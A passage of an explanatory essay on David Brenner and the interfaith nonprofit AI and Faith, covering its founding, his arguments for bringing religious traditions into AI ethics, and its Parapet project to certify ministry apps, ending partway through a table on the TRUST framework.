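# David Brenner and AI and Faith: the case for religious traditions in AI ethics

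## How a retired lawyer founded AI and Faith, 2017 to 2022

David Brenner, a retired Seattle lawyer, founded the interfaith nonprofit AI and Faith and chairs its board. He thinks the world's major religions belong in AI ethics, the debate over which values should govern how people design, sell, use and regulate artificial intelligence. AI and Faith recruits engineers, theologians, lawyers, pastors and other professionals, whom it calls Experts. It publishes their essays and finds them places on conference panels. It is an educational body and does not lobby. Its stated goal for AI is "human flourishing", meaning people living well, with dignity, agency and good relationships.

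Brenner practised law for 35 years in Washington, DC and Seattle, mostly on matters of technology, risk management and insurance, according to AI and Faith. Much of his work was suing insurers for policyholders, who in later years were mainly technology companies. His father was a Baptist minister, and Brenner became an elder at University Presbyterian Church, on the edge of the University of Washington. He left the law around 2016. In *How Beautiful Orthodoxy Fits into This Couple’s Calling*, a Christianity Today interview from about early 2017, he described spending a year looking for "bridge builders" who could reach across the political and cultural split among American evangelicals, but he did not mention AI.

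### AI ethics in 2017

AI ethics was then a young field, and technology companies funded much of it. Brenner and his co-founders surveyed the field in AI and Faith's first public notice, *Announcing the Formation of “Faith Perspectives on AI”*. They counted industry-sponsored programs started in the previous eighteen months at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Harvard and MIT. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had also set up the Partnership on AI, a responsible AI association that also admits nonprofits and academic bodies. Among its 20 or so additional partners, Brenner's group could find only one with a religious orientation, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University.

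The founders had searched the internet and found few religious organizations working on AI at a sophisticated level. An internet search is limited evidence, but Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, later agreed with them. He told AI and Faith in 2019 that nobody else was doing this work across both religions and academic disciplines. The founders named no religious group that had asked to join the Partnership and been refused, so the gap may have been due as much to religious bodies' lack of interest as to any hostility from the industry.

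Some questions in the field were practical, such as privacy, discrimination and job losses. Others were about machines that might one day outthink people. "The big question was robot overlords," Brenner told the Beatrice Institute's podcast in 2023, in an interview with Gretchen Huizinga, who sits on AI and Faith's board.

### The library book

The idea of robot overlords also drew Brenner in. He told Huizinga that he saw a book the librarian had propped up on a shelf in his church's library. He thought its premise silly, since his own work on technology risk had been about web liability and cybersecurity. But when he saw the names of Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the back, he decided to pay more attention.

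Brenner calls the book *Man's Final Invention*, but Linda Kinstler, in her 2021 New York Times essay *Can Silicon Valley find God?*, identifies it as James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. AI and Faith once printed the title as *Our Final Solution*. Barrat (2013) warned that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence in as little as a decade, and that it could threaten human existence. Musk did recommend the book, according to its publisher, as one of five that everyone should read about the future.

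The other influence was the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, though Brenner's reaction to him was closer to offence. Harari's *Homo Deus* describes a future in which algorithms run the world and a religion of data replaces both humanism and the older faiths. Kinstler reports that Brenner found this both false and blasphemous. Harari also wrote, in a passage the founders quoted, that the scriptures of the traditional religions "don't have anything to say about genetic engineering or artificial intelligence". He added that most priests, rabbis and muftis did not understand the latest computer science.

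The founders answered by pointing to people more than to scripture. Hundreds if not thousands of technology professionals around Seattle were religious, they wrote, and these people understood the machines perfectly well. This is a fair reply to the remark about ignorant clergy, but it does not answer Harari's other point, because an engineer's churchgoing does not show that the Bible offers guidance on machine learning. Brenner took up that point in the fuller argument he made from 2023 on.

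To test whether anyone else cared, Brenner helped put on programs about AI and faith at University Presbyterian and at a second church on the edge of Amazon's campus. The second church was almost certainly Union Church, which became a founding partner. People liked the programs, and through them he built a network of churchgoing professors at the University of Washington, technology workers, and pastors.

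### When it began, and who began it

The date depends on what one counts as a beginning. Brenner himself, in AI and Faith's *Launching Purposefully and Strategically into 2024*, puts the launch in late 2017. That fits the first notice, which is undated but cites a newspaper column of October 25, 2017 as recent. At that stage the group was called Faith Perspectives on AI and was a consortium of seven organizations:

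- the Muslim Association of Puget Sound
- Temple De Hirsch Sinai, a Seattle synagogue
- University Presbyterian Church
- Union Church
- the business school of Seattle Pacific University
- TheoTech, a Christian entrepreneurship firm
- the comparative religion program at the University of Washington

The individual professionals first gathered in January 2018, according to AI and Faith's *Reflections on 2018 and a Look Ahead to 2019*, and the name AI and Faith dates from about then. The early members recalled in AI and Faith's *Means and Ends for AI and for Faith* that they picked it because the two words seemed such an unlikely pair. The group incorporated as a Washington nonprofit later in 2018 and received federal tax exemption on December 19. West Side Presbyterian Church's *Getting Our (Biblical) Story Straight on AI and Christian Discipleship* gives the founding year as 2018, which is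 correct for the legal entity, though the project itself began in late 2017, the date Brenner gives.

Sources also differ on who founded AI and Faith. The organization has called Brenner "our founder", but in *Looking Forward to 2026* its executive director, Greg Cootsona, names Thomas Osborn, a business strategist and founding member of Union Church, as co-founder. *Thomas Osborn*, his profile in AI and Faith's directory, also calls him co-founder and says he joined in April 2018. That was some months after the first notice, which listed Brenner, the business ethicist Bruce Baker and the lawyer Salah Dandan as contacts. Most likely, Brenner started the effort with several others in 2017 and Osborn helped turn it into an organization the next year.

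### Why he made it interfaith

Brenner was raised evangelical, but he chose to make AI and Faith pluralist rather than Christian. People of several religions work together in it, each speaking from their own beliefs, without trying to merge their religions. He took the model from his volunteer work in global health.

In *Faith at Work Over the Life Course*, Brenner (2020) recounts that his law firm asked him in 2008 to lead its service to nonprofits. He went to a meeting of the Washington Global Health Alliance, a new umbrella group for Seattle's many global health organizations, where he offered the director his firm's legal services and mentioned in passing that he attended a big church. The firm got the work, but she was more interested in his church, because the Alliance wanted a link to religious congregations and had nobody to build it. Brenner helped start a committee, which he co-chaired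 with a Muslim doctor and a Jewish prosthetics expert, to develop best practices for sending volunteer doctors and nurses on short medical and disaster relief missions.

The Gates Foundation, the largest foundation in the world, had not been talking to World Vision, which Brenner describes as the largest religious relief agency, though its offices were just down the freeway. He saw that neither had to approach the other directly once a third party offered a structure and a subject they both cared about. He also concluded that secular organizations listened better when the major religions turned up together and made the points on which they agreed. After two decades of feeling awkward about discussing his faith with his law partners, he found that it came up naturally while he worked next to Muslims and Jews on maternal health.

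It is unclear how well the model carries over to AI, and the evidence for it is one man's recollection of one committee. The Alliance's director wanted the congregations involved because they could supply volunteers for a job that needed doing. In 2017 no AI company had asked clergy for help, so although Brenner had the neutral structure and the shared subject, he had to create the demand himself.

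In its 2018 launch post, AI and Faith said it would presuppose some common values but no common theology, and would not speak with a single voice. It welcomed scholars and engineers without any religion as long as they saw the use of having religious people in the discussion. The group also conceded that the religious community would have to earn its place in that discussion through technical knowledge, because claiming strong ethical traditions would not be enough.

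Working with other religions also brought different concerns to the group's attention. When Brenner approached two large mosques in the Seattle area, he found that they were well ahead of him in thinking about AI. Yasmin Ali, who works in computing and helped found the Muslim Association of Puget Sound, told Kinstler why: "People of color are being profiled, Muslims are being profiled". Surveillance was already a problem for those congregations, whatever one thought about superintelligence.

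### First public notice, 2018 to 2020

In December 2018 the group co-hosted an "unconference", a meeting with no preset program, at Seattle Pacific University. The following April the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention released a statement of principles on AI. Brenner called the statement "a pioneering move" in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), but he thought it was strong on theology and weaker on "the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology".

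The Seattle Times sent a reporter that autumn to Queen Anne Lutheran Church, where about 30 people had come to a basement talk on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, perhaps even death, through technology. Brenner was in the audience. Melissa Hellmann (2019), in *Faith groups reckon with artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying that AI raises "fundamental life questions" which have now become business ones. He meant that companies were settling questions of free will, privacy and human dignity as they designed products. He also asked whether robots should ever have rights, even if they could function just as people do, or whether that would be "like giving your refrigerator rights". The comparison suggests he thought they should not. A Seattle Times article about the group, probably this one, also led Huizinga to join. Her husband read it on a treadmill, and she eventually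 rang Brenner.

AI and Faith's essays from these years are exploratory. *Means and Ends for AI and for Faith*, from autumn 2019, opens with a computer saleswoman who asks, politely but doubtfully, whether religion has anything to say about AI. It answers that technology companies and religions offer people some of the same goods, intimacy and transcendence, and that religions have learned to put boundaries around them. It admits religion's record of child abuse, terrorism and extremism, then asserts that "unboundaried" online relationships are even worse. As proof it offers the trauma of Facebook's contract moderators, which is real but far too little to support such a sweeping comparison.

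A course for congregations also began in August 2020, with several dozen people on the opening video call, according to AI and Faith's *Digital Curriculum for Faith Congregations Launched*.

### Faith employee groups

Brenner's most concrete idea from this period was to work through religious employees inside the companies. Many large American firms recognize employee resource groups, which are voluntary associations of staff who share a background or identity. Faith employee resource groups are usually open to several faiths because the companies prefer it. Since 2020 AI and Faith has worked with the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation, which runs a national conference for these groups, to get their members talking to their employers' ethics and compliance officers.

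The method goes in steps. Suppose a company assigns an engineer to software that screens job applicants.

1. She begins with a belief, say that every person has equal worth before God.
2. She works out what the belief implies for this product. Perhaps it means that no applicant should lose a job for reasons nobody can explain. She now has a personal ethical position, and can judge whether she is at peace with doing the work.
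3. She finds out how her employer justifies the product and compares its reasons with her own.
4. She takes the difference to the company's ethics officers as a question, and offers to help them.

AI and Faith gives hiring software and robots in health care as examples, but the engineer's reasoning is only an illustration. The last step is friendly, since Brenner wants religious employees to be allies of ethics officers. He thinks those officers are in a tough spot because they have to reconcile principles with the profit motive.

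AI and Faith first taught this at the foundation's second conference, in February 2021. Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *Connecting Faith-Oriented Tech Professionals and Corporate Ethics Offices* (2021) describes a program of three half-hour panels and a one-hour workshop on how to get from a belief to a position on a real problem. The speakers included Frank Torres, director of public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The third conference, in May 2022, drew 300 leaders of faith groups and related organizations. According to AI and Faith's *National Faith ERG Conference Produces Great New Conversations and Connections*, about 75 of them came to its panels, one of which Brenner chaired. Individual employee groups then began asking for the same session at their monthly meetings.

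The method had an audience, but it is much less clear whether it changes any products. AI and Faith's report on the 2022 conference gives the numbers of panelists and new contacts but names no product that a company altered. The second step is also harder than an hour's workshop allows for, because two devout engineers could start from the same belief and disagree about the same hiring tool. The route also ends at a corporate ethics office, which may not have much power. The foundation conceded in its own announcement that such offices "struggle for influence themselves". Kinstler found that companies tolerate religious employee groups so long as faith does not obstruct the work, and a serious ethical objection might obstruct it.

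### How large the network grew

For its first year and a half, AI and Faith recruited only in the Pacific Northwest. In July 2019, at Green's urging, the board voted to recruit nationally, and the number of Experts roughly doubled in six months. Brenner wrote that summer in *AI and Faith*, an invitation to fellow Seattle Presbyterians, that the group was adding more Experts every week.

| Date | Experts | Source |
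|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 26 | AI and Faith |
| About August 2019 | almost 40 | Brenner |
| January 2020 | 54 | AI and Faith |
| January 2021 | over 60 | Religious Freedom & Business Foundation |
| July 2021 | almost 80 | Kinstler |
| 2023 | 130 | Beatrice Institute |
| March 2024 | 165 | West Side Presbyterian Church |

By the end of 2023 the Experts lived in thirteen countries. They were volunteers with jobs elsewhere, and the membership figures count everyone who agreed to join, however little they did. The budget is a better measure of the organization's size. In 2022 AI and Faith took in about $14,200 and spent about $14,600, according to Intellispect, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Brenner did the executive director's job himself for six years. When he stepped back at the end of 2023, the organization was still raising the money to pay a successor.

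## Brenner's argument for religion in AI ethics, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the questions that had seemed theoretical to Brenner in 2017 were "on everybody's radar screen". He made his case most fully in August 2023, in the Beatrice Institute interview, and added to it in essays for AI and Faith until the end of 2025. Huizinga, as a member of his board, agreed with most of it and rarely pressed him, so the argument comes out in pieces. It makes four claims:

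- AI raises questions that religions have worked on for thousands of years.
- Everyone in AI ethics brings values to it, and secular ethicists often leave the basis of theirs unstated.
- Religious believers are most of humanity, and some of them build AI.
- Secular institutions listen better when the religions cooperate.

The claims about numbers and cooperation are about getting religious views heard. Both could be true even if religions had nothing useful to say about AI, so the case for religious wisdom depends on the other two claims.

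### Old questions

Brenner told Huizinga that the big questions of AI are "the same as the big questions of faith". He meant the questions of how people differ from the things they make, whether they have free will, what life and work are for, and where truth and justice come from. This is his answer to Harari, who had written that the scriptures contain nothing relevant to AI, though Brenner does not claim that the Bible contains advice on machine learning. He thinks that AI poses old problems in a new form, and that religions have had four millennia of practice in applying their teaching to new circumstances. In *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F’s Strong 2025* (2025), he quotes AI and Faith's tag line, which offers "the world's oldest wisdom" for the newest challenges.

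He also thinks technologists have reinvented some religious ideas. Some hope to outlive their bodies by uploading their minds to computers, which he compares to the Christian belief in an eternal soul.

Brenner's answer to Harari works fairly well for questions about identity and purpose. It helps less with the daily work of AI ethics, where people argue about how many false matches a facial recognition system may make, or who pays when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. A tradition's age is also weak evidence of its wisdom, because its followers can work on a question for 4,000 years and still get it wrong. Nonreligious philosophers, too, have long thought about free will.

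### Unstated values and Anthropic's constitution

Brenner would like to ask the ethicists at big technology companies, "who do you say we are, and why do you say that?" He expects them to answer from Enlightenment humanism that everyone deserves fairness and respect "for unarticulated reasons, but just because we are". He does not object to these values, but he argues that they also come from somewhere, so the people who hold them should state them openly and compare them with religious values.

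Brenner cited Anthropic as a concrete case. The company trains its model, Claude, with a constitution, a written statement of principles that the model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. Brenner had just read about this in the New York Times and admitted he would have to learn more. "But who made the constitution?" he asked. "Where did those rules come from?" He agreed that AI models need a moral framework but said it "shouldn't just be what bubbles up from big tech".

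Anthropic had in fact explained where the rules came from. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI constitution to promote ethical behavior and development* that the company chose principles like those in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they "enjoy broad agreement". It added some because they had worked well in its research, and based others on digital platforms' terms of service. Apple's terms were among these, according to Fortune (2026).

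So Brenner's suspicion was about half right. Governments wrote the Declaration, but Anthropic's staff decided which principles to use. A new constitution replaced the list in January 2026, this time with help from religious and ethics leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). It is over 20,000 words long, and its primary author is Anthropic's Amanda Askell, according to Lawfare. Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", since people everywhere like respect and dislike manipulation. Brenner could reply that agreement does not make a value right, but he relies on agreement himself when he asks the religions to speak together.

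Brenner's complaint about unstated foundations applies better to corporate lists of principles than to secular ethics as a whole. Kant and Mill wrote at length about why people deserve respect and why their happiness matters. Leaving out the reasons can also be useful, because people who disagree about them can then sign the same text. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) counts this ability to speak across traditions as an advantage of the UN Declaration.

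### Three quarters of the world

Brenner talks about pulling "the big levers of faith". The biggest is the number of believers, because AI companies want to sell to them. Believers who work at those companies have less influence, but they are "right there at the engine". He also mentions clergy, whom many people trust, and American voters.

Brenner says that three quarters of the world's people belong to five religions. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) puts Christians at 28.8% of the world's population in 2020, Muslims at 25.6%, Hindus at 14.9%, Buddhists at 4.1% and Jews at 0.2%, for a total of 73.6%, which is close to his figure. By Pew's figures, he was wrong to add that Confucianism and Daoism would bring in "a good deal more", because all other religions together, including Daoism, make up 2.2%. However, Pew classifies people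 by how they describe themselves, so it would count someone who keeps Confucian customs but claims no religion as unaffiliated.

The trend slightly weakens Brenner's argument. The share of the world's people with a religion fell from 76.7% in 2010 to 75.8% in 2020. In the United States, where the companies he most wants to influence are based, the share without a religion rose from 16.5% to 29.7%.

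Brenner doesn't say how many of the people who build AI are believers. He points to the many Hindu engineers who came from India, which is reasonable but hard to quantify. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* describes the Bay Area as "famously irreligious" and reports that San Francisco's Christian population is about the size it was a decade ago, despite the recent talk of faith in technology circles.

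Numbers like these give companies a commercial reason to listen to believers, and governments a democratic one. They do not show that believers want the same things from AI. Someone who ticks "Christian" on a census form may have no opinion about facial recognition, and Brenner grants that faith motivates people "to a greater or lesser degree". In his 2023 year-end essay for AI and Faith, he adds that believers can use their commercial and political influence only if they can organize well enough.

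### Speaking together

Brenner learned from his global health work to lead with what religions agree on, but he does not want anyone to water down their beliefs to reach agreement. He told Huizinga that he could describe the Holy Spirit to a room of AI and Faith's Experts exactly as he had just described it to her, and that he would find it "deeply frustrating" if he couldn't. He has been surprised by how much the group's Jewish and Muslim research fellows agree on law as a foundation for ethics.

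Secular bodies showed little sign of listening by the end of 2023. Brenner noted that the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park had excluded religious organizations that November, and that the UN's new AI advisory body had one religious adviser, the Vatican's Paolo Benanti, among 39 participants. This does not refute his argument, since nobody knows whether a joint delegation would have done better. But his two aims conflict, because the points on which all the religions agree are the ones that get a hearing, and they are also likely to be the least religious part of what believers have to say.

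### What he draws from Christianity

When Brenner speaks as a Christian, he sums up the Bible as a story in four stages: God creates the world, human beings fall within the first three chapters of Genesis, Christ redeems them, and God restores what they damaged.

He bases most of his thinking about AI on the fall. If human nature is damaged, he says, then "bad things are almost certain to happen, no matter how good the tool". If something can be used for both good and bad ends, people will use it for both. He explains chatbots' falsehoods in the same way. A model has no intention to lie, but it learns from what people have written, and people deceive one another. He had earlier turned two stories from Genesis into questions for the technology industry, in a passage of Kinstler's essay that AI and Faith (2021) reprinted. He drew "Can you know too much?" from the fall and "Can you try too hard?"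 from the tower of Babel, which people tried to build up to heaven.

A security engineer with no religion would also assume that somebody will misuse the product. The Christian doctrine goes further and counts the engineer among the people who might misuse it. As Huizinga put it, people in technology talk about "the bad actor" as though it were always someone else.

For Brenner, redemption means that the Holy Spirit can change people's hearts, so better conduct is possible. Restoration gives Christians work to do in the meantime. He thinks AI can help with that work, for example through new medical treatments and aid for people with disabilities.

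Two other biblical passages guide Brenner on how to use AI. In Isaiah 44, a man burns half a log to cook his food and warm his room, then carves the other half into an idol and worships it. Brenner expects people to treat AI the same way. Because it is so useful and so much like us, he says, "it's going to run our lives and we'll fall in love with it". But he also thinks that Christians who refuse to take AI in hand would be like the servant in the parable of the talents, whose master banishes him for burying the money left with him instead of using it.

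Brenner calls the course between the two "stewardship," meaning that people should put AI to good use without letting it rule them. This is sensible but does not settle much, since Christians could quote Isaiah to argue for no longer building chatbots or the parable to argue for building them faster.

### Risk and regulation

Brenner does not trust AI developers to police themselves. "We can't trust the creators," he told Huizinga, because capitalism and political power now have "a giant tool to wield". In his 2023 year-end essay, he wrote that the prospect of profit can overwhelm individuals' ethical concerns.

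In an August 2023 AI and Faith essay, *The Leveraging Power of Wise and Hopeful AI Stories*, Brenner compared two extreme stories about AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treats AI as a treasure to pursue. The writer Paul Kingsnorth, whom Brenner calls Paul Northcote, treats it as a monster and recommends ascesis, or self-denial, in which people decide which technologies to refuse and stick to that decision. Brenner finds Kingsnorth's story more compelling than Andreessen's but too limited. He adds a third from Michael Paulus, an AI and Faith adviser, who reads the Book of Revelation as a vision of a renewed world that has already begun to appear in this one.

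Andreessen argues against new AI laws with an analogy to Prohibition. As Fortune (2023) summarizes it, devout "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining America, while "bootleggers" stood to get rich from the ban. People who worry about AI are the Baptists, and big companies hoping for protection from competitors are the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm, introducing *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), says that the free market should decide AI's future.

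Brenner, a Baptist minister's son, replied that a lot of good can come from AI "if it's more regulated than Marc Andreessen would like". That is a low bar, and he did not say which rules he had in mind. He also did not answer the point about bootleggers, though anyone who distrusts the big developers as much as he does ought to worry that those companies will shape the rules to suit themselves.

He calls himself an optimist "by faith". He believes the world is heading for a good end, whatever happens in the short, medium or even long term. His optimism therefore doesn't depend on AI going well. He says "I'm in between" about the technology itself.

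He also weighed the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, using *AI vs The Bomb*, an essay by Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame who advises AI and Faith. Howard calls the comparison neither valid nor helpful. Scientists know how a nuclear war would kill people, through blast, radiation and a cloud of particles that blocks the sun, but they have no such account of how AI could cause human extinction. Howard also describes an "apocalyptic fallacy". If you treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad, it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, and you can no longer weigh risks against benefits.

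This is a good objection to infinite costs, but someone could give extinction a very large finite cost, and then its probability would matter again. A lack of settled science also doesn't show that a risk is small. Howard prefers regulating specific risks and praises the EU's AI Act. He wrote as though the European Parliament's vote of June 2023 had made it law, but it became law only in 2024.

Brenner reports Howard's main conclusion correctly. He then says that the world has never faced this kind of surveillance and control, a point not in Howard's essay. He also takes the warnings more seriously than Howard does. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, Brenner thought it "has to get your attention".

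### Religion's bad record

Brenner himself said that a lot of people would object that "the last thing we want at the table is sectarian religion", given what religions have done throughout history and still do. According to Kinstler, many technologists see traditional religions as sources of subjugation.

Brenner replies that believers should join the debate "from a position of equal corruption". He considers religious institutions as corrupt as any others, so believers bring "some wisdom" but not necessarily better behaviour. But he thinks faith can change individuals, and that great things sometimes follow. For example, he credits the Second Great Awakening, a Protestant revival in America before the Civil War, with abolitionism and movements for women's equality and the poor.

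This admission supports including religious traditions in AI ethics more than it supports giving them special authority. But if their wisdom has not made religious institutions behave any better, it is unclear why it would work on AI companies. The history is also more mixed than his example suggests. Southern Baptists formed their own convention in 1845 after northern Baptists refused to appoint slaveholders as missionaries. Brenner counts that convention, which adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, among the denominations worth working with. If he credits faith for the abolitionists but blames human nature for the slaveholders, no historical evidence could count against his argument.

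Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, raises a different objection. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, she doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers about AI ethics and calls the companies' interest in it "at best" a distraction. Brenner's humility about religious history does not address her objection, which is about where attention goes.

### Analysis: do shared values add anything?

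If the religions are to speak where they agree, it matters whether their agreement adds anything to secular ethics. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-led statement from 2020, is a useful test. Benanti, its chief architect, says in AEI's *How the Vatican is shaping the ethics of artificial intelligence* that 21 religions signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024, and that its six principles can unite most people on Earth. Public Square Magazine lists the principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

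A secular ethics committee could have written that list. According to RAND, much of the Call's ethical language comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic also drew on for its first constitution. AI and Faith's own analysis, *AI and Ethics*, describes the Call as a baseline that is "far from exhaustive" for secular or religious use. Kinstler likewise describes AI and Faith's goals as "classically liberal ones" and says its members do not want AI to increase surveillance, inequality or disenfranchisement.

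Religion might still add motivation. In AI and Faith's *AI&F's Secondary Superpower in Five Words* (2024), Brenner describes a guide to misinformation in which six Experts from different traditions explain why truth deserves protection. He thinks this improves on secular guides because it gives people a stronger reason to act. That is plausible, since a believer may feel more bound by a duty to God than by workplace rules, but he offers no measurement of the effect on behaviour.

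The more distinctive ideas are those that not all the religions share. Isaiah's warning about idols is probably Brenner's best contribution from scripture, because by its standard, devotion to a machine is wrong even when the user is happy, and none of the Rome Call's six principles covers that. But Isaiah was mocking people who worship carved images, and many Hindus use carved images in worship. Brenner's Hindu colleagues could accept a warning about dependence on machines, but they would need different grounds for it.

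Disagreement among religions is a harder problem. The University of Oxford's *Faith meets code* (2026) points out that religions differ as much from one another as from the secular world, and Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told The Philadelphia Inquirer that religious communities "see priorities differently". Brenner's advice is to ask together how to love one's neighbour rather than get bogged down in doctrine.

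Brenner has a more practical answer for religious chatbots. He thinks each tradition should have its own, to avoid a chatbot that blends them into a new religion. That could work for a Catholic study tool, but it does not help with a general-purpose model that has to answer everyone. If a teenager asked such a model how to leave her parents' religion, some believers would want it to help her, others would want it to send her back to her family or clergy, and devout people of the same religion might disagree. Brenner has no procedure for deciding. He can fairly say that he only asked for religious people to take part in the discussion, but a developer who invited them would still have to choose among their answers.

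### A worked example: AI and the law

In his April 2025 AI and Faith essay, *AI's Wrestling Match with the Law*, Brenner writes about a field he knows well. He thinks AI is changing how lawyers and judges work, who gets to be a lawyer, and what people understand the law to be.

Brenner starts with the AI tools that lawyers use for research, drafting and sorting evidence, then turns to the courts. Judges deciding on bail, sentencing and parole increasingly use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Private companies make these tools and usually refuse to disclose how the tools work, saying the models are their intellectual property. A judge who follows the score may feel that the decision is more "defensible" without fully understanding its basis. Defendants also can't see how the score was calculated, so they can't easily challenge it.

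His most original point is about precedent. In a common law system, judges base their rulings on earlier decisions, and lawyers traditionally argue from a few cases that closely resemble their own. AI could analyse thousands of cases and show the judge which side they favour overall. Brenner points out that no judge could read all those cases to check the result, and he fears that lawyers would lose the skill of careful comparison. A ruling's authority also depends on which court made it and how similar the facts were, so a thousand loosely related cases may deserve less weight than one decision from a higher court. An AI tool would need to weigh these factors correctly, and the judge would have to trust the result.

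He also expects fewer jobs for young lawyers and legal assistants, because AI does the research and drafting they used to start on. The profession would lose their fresh perspectives. Brenner compares the likely loss of skill to what Google Maps has done to people's sense of direction. He sees a benefit in cheaper wills and property transfers for people who cannot afford a lawyer, but asks who will be accountable for a bot's malpractice.

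He hopes for "a draw", in which courts use both human and AI abilities. He does not say which should prevail when a judge and a risk score disagree, and he proposes no rule requiring the companies to open up their models.

Hardly any of this depends on religion. Brenner says that the rule of law is a cornerstone of human flourishing, which connects the subject to AI and Faith's work, but he cites no scripture and never mentions the fall. To show that human judgment is unreliable, he cites research on memory and mental shortcuts. His legal career explains the essay much better than his Presbyterianism does. He also left out relevant religious material. Jewish and Muslim jurists have argued for centuries about how far a judge may depart from earlier authorities, and he had praised their legal traditions to Huizinga two years before.

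## What AI and Faith has done to act on the argument, 2023 to 2026

### The White House, Bletchley and the UN

In June 2023 the White House asked the public to comment on its priorities for AI. Ben Dynkin, a volunteer fellow at AI and Faith, brought the request to the group's leaders on June 23 and drafted most of a reply over the Fourth of July holiday. Brenner, Howard and three others helped him, and they filed it 45 minutes before the deadline. According to AI and Faith's *AI&F Responds to White House RFI on National AI Strategy*, the 10-page reply answered five of the request's 29 questions, and more than a dozen Experts from different religions and professions signed it.

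They asked the White House to consult religious engineers, ethicists, theologians and leaders, and supported the request with examples from AI and Faith's newsletter. The group's summary mentions no rule or safeguard that it wanted the government to adopt. This suits an organization that does not lobby, but officials would have learned little from the document beyond whom to consult.

At the end of that year, Brenner also complained about who had been invited to the Bletchley summit and the UN advisory body. In his year-end essay for AI and Faith, he wrote that excluding religious organizations from Bletchley had led to the founding of a new commission on AI and faith in London that December. The commission brings together senior people from religious and civic groups, and AI and Faith now lists it in *Our Partners*.

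His complaint about the UN is weaker. He counted one religious adviser among 39, but he counted only official representatives, and some of the other 38 were presumably believers. When the founders answered Harari in 2017, they pointed to religious engineers whom no church had appointed. By that reasoning, believers on the UN body should count too. The one official representative, Benanti, became an adviser to AI and Faith in autumn 2024.

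### A seat in the Partnership on AI

AI and Faith joined the Partnership on AI, whose shortage of religious members had bothered Brenner in 2017. The Partnership admitted five other nonprofits at the same time, including the Associated Press and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Members do most of the Partnership's work in task forces, according to AI and Faith's *Partnership on AI Announces New Partners at Annual Meeting in London*.

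The Partnership grew from 110 members in 2023 to 130 in 2025, and Brenner says AI and Faith was still the only "overtly faith-oriented" one. About half a dozen of AI and Faith's Experts have taken part in the Partnership in various roles. In 2025 the Partnership invited AI and Faith to name someone to a new steering committee on AI and human connection, and the group chose Neylan McBaine, one of its advisers. The subject suits AI and Faith, whose founder expects people to fall in love with AI. Brenner's year-end reports describe these roles but don't mention any Partnership recommendation that an Expert changed.

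### Parapet: why certify ministry apps?

AI and Faith's most ambitious project is Parapet, which aims to set standards for AI tools used in Christian ministry and to certify tools that meet them. AI and Faith says work on it began in October 2023, though the project got its name two years later.

Developers now sell churches Bible chatbots, prayer prompts and apps that follow a sermon and answer questions about it afterwards. In *What can we learn from the US pastor...*, Crumpler describes a Californian pastor who went further and made a digital double of himself to help his congregation.

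One danger is bad doctrine. Brenner wrote in 2023 that such tools would have to "uphold orthodox beliefs" as well as protect users' data. Another danger is how the data is used, which AI and Faith explains in *Governing AI in God's House* (2025), an essay for the Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network. Suppose a woman types a prayer request into her church's app. The software might treat it as a sign of mental illness, combine it with other information about her, and pass the result to church leaders, who could use it for pastoral care or for commercial purposes. She never agreed to this, and her pastor may not know that the software does it.

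Brenner models his solution on the Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability (ECFA), which has set voluntary standards for the finances and governance of evangelical charities since the late 1970s. It accredits over 2,700 of them, according to Christianity Today's *Moral Failures by Christian Leaders Are a Huge Problem* (2024). Brenner expects app makers to comply with his standards for similar reasons, because a certified app would earn trust, attract donations and investment, and sell better.

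The comparison has limits because an auditor can check a charity's books against its bank statements, but a chatbot can give a different answer each time someone asks it the same question, and its maker can replace the underlying model overnight. A seal can also leave out important risks. In 2024, after 45 years of setting financial standards, ECFA announced plans for a standard on leaders' integrity, because moral failures had become one of the greatest financial risks to ministries.

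### What Parapet would check

Parapet's technical half comes from the IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers. In 2019 the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide to building AI around human well-being. It also has a related series of technical standards, P7000, and a certification program, CertifAIEd, that assesses AI products on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. AI and Faith wants to use these standards for data, privacy and security, and to add a Christian ethical framework, independent assessments and continued monitoring.

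The Christian framework is called TRUST. Quintin McGrath, a retired Deloitte technology executive, and Trish Shaw, a British AI ethics consultant, designed it. The first T stands for theological alignment, the R for relational impact, the U for utility and justice, the S for stewardship and sustainability, and the last T for transparency and accountability, according to AI and Faith's *Review of AI&F’s Plenary and Workshops at the 2025 WEA Conference*.

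McGrath (2025), in *AI Ethical Framework*, groups test questions under four headings that closely match the five letters, though he doesn't use the acronym there. The table pairs his questions with the letters, and its last column applies the questions to an imaginary chatbot that takes prayer requests.

| Item | McGrath's questions, condensed | Applied to a prayer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Theological alignment | Does the tool honour people as made in God's image? Does it affect their moral agency? | Does it promise a sick user that God will heal her? |
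| Relational impact | Does it strengthen relationships with God and other people, or substitute for them? | Does it put a lonely user in touch with anyone at church? |
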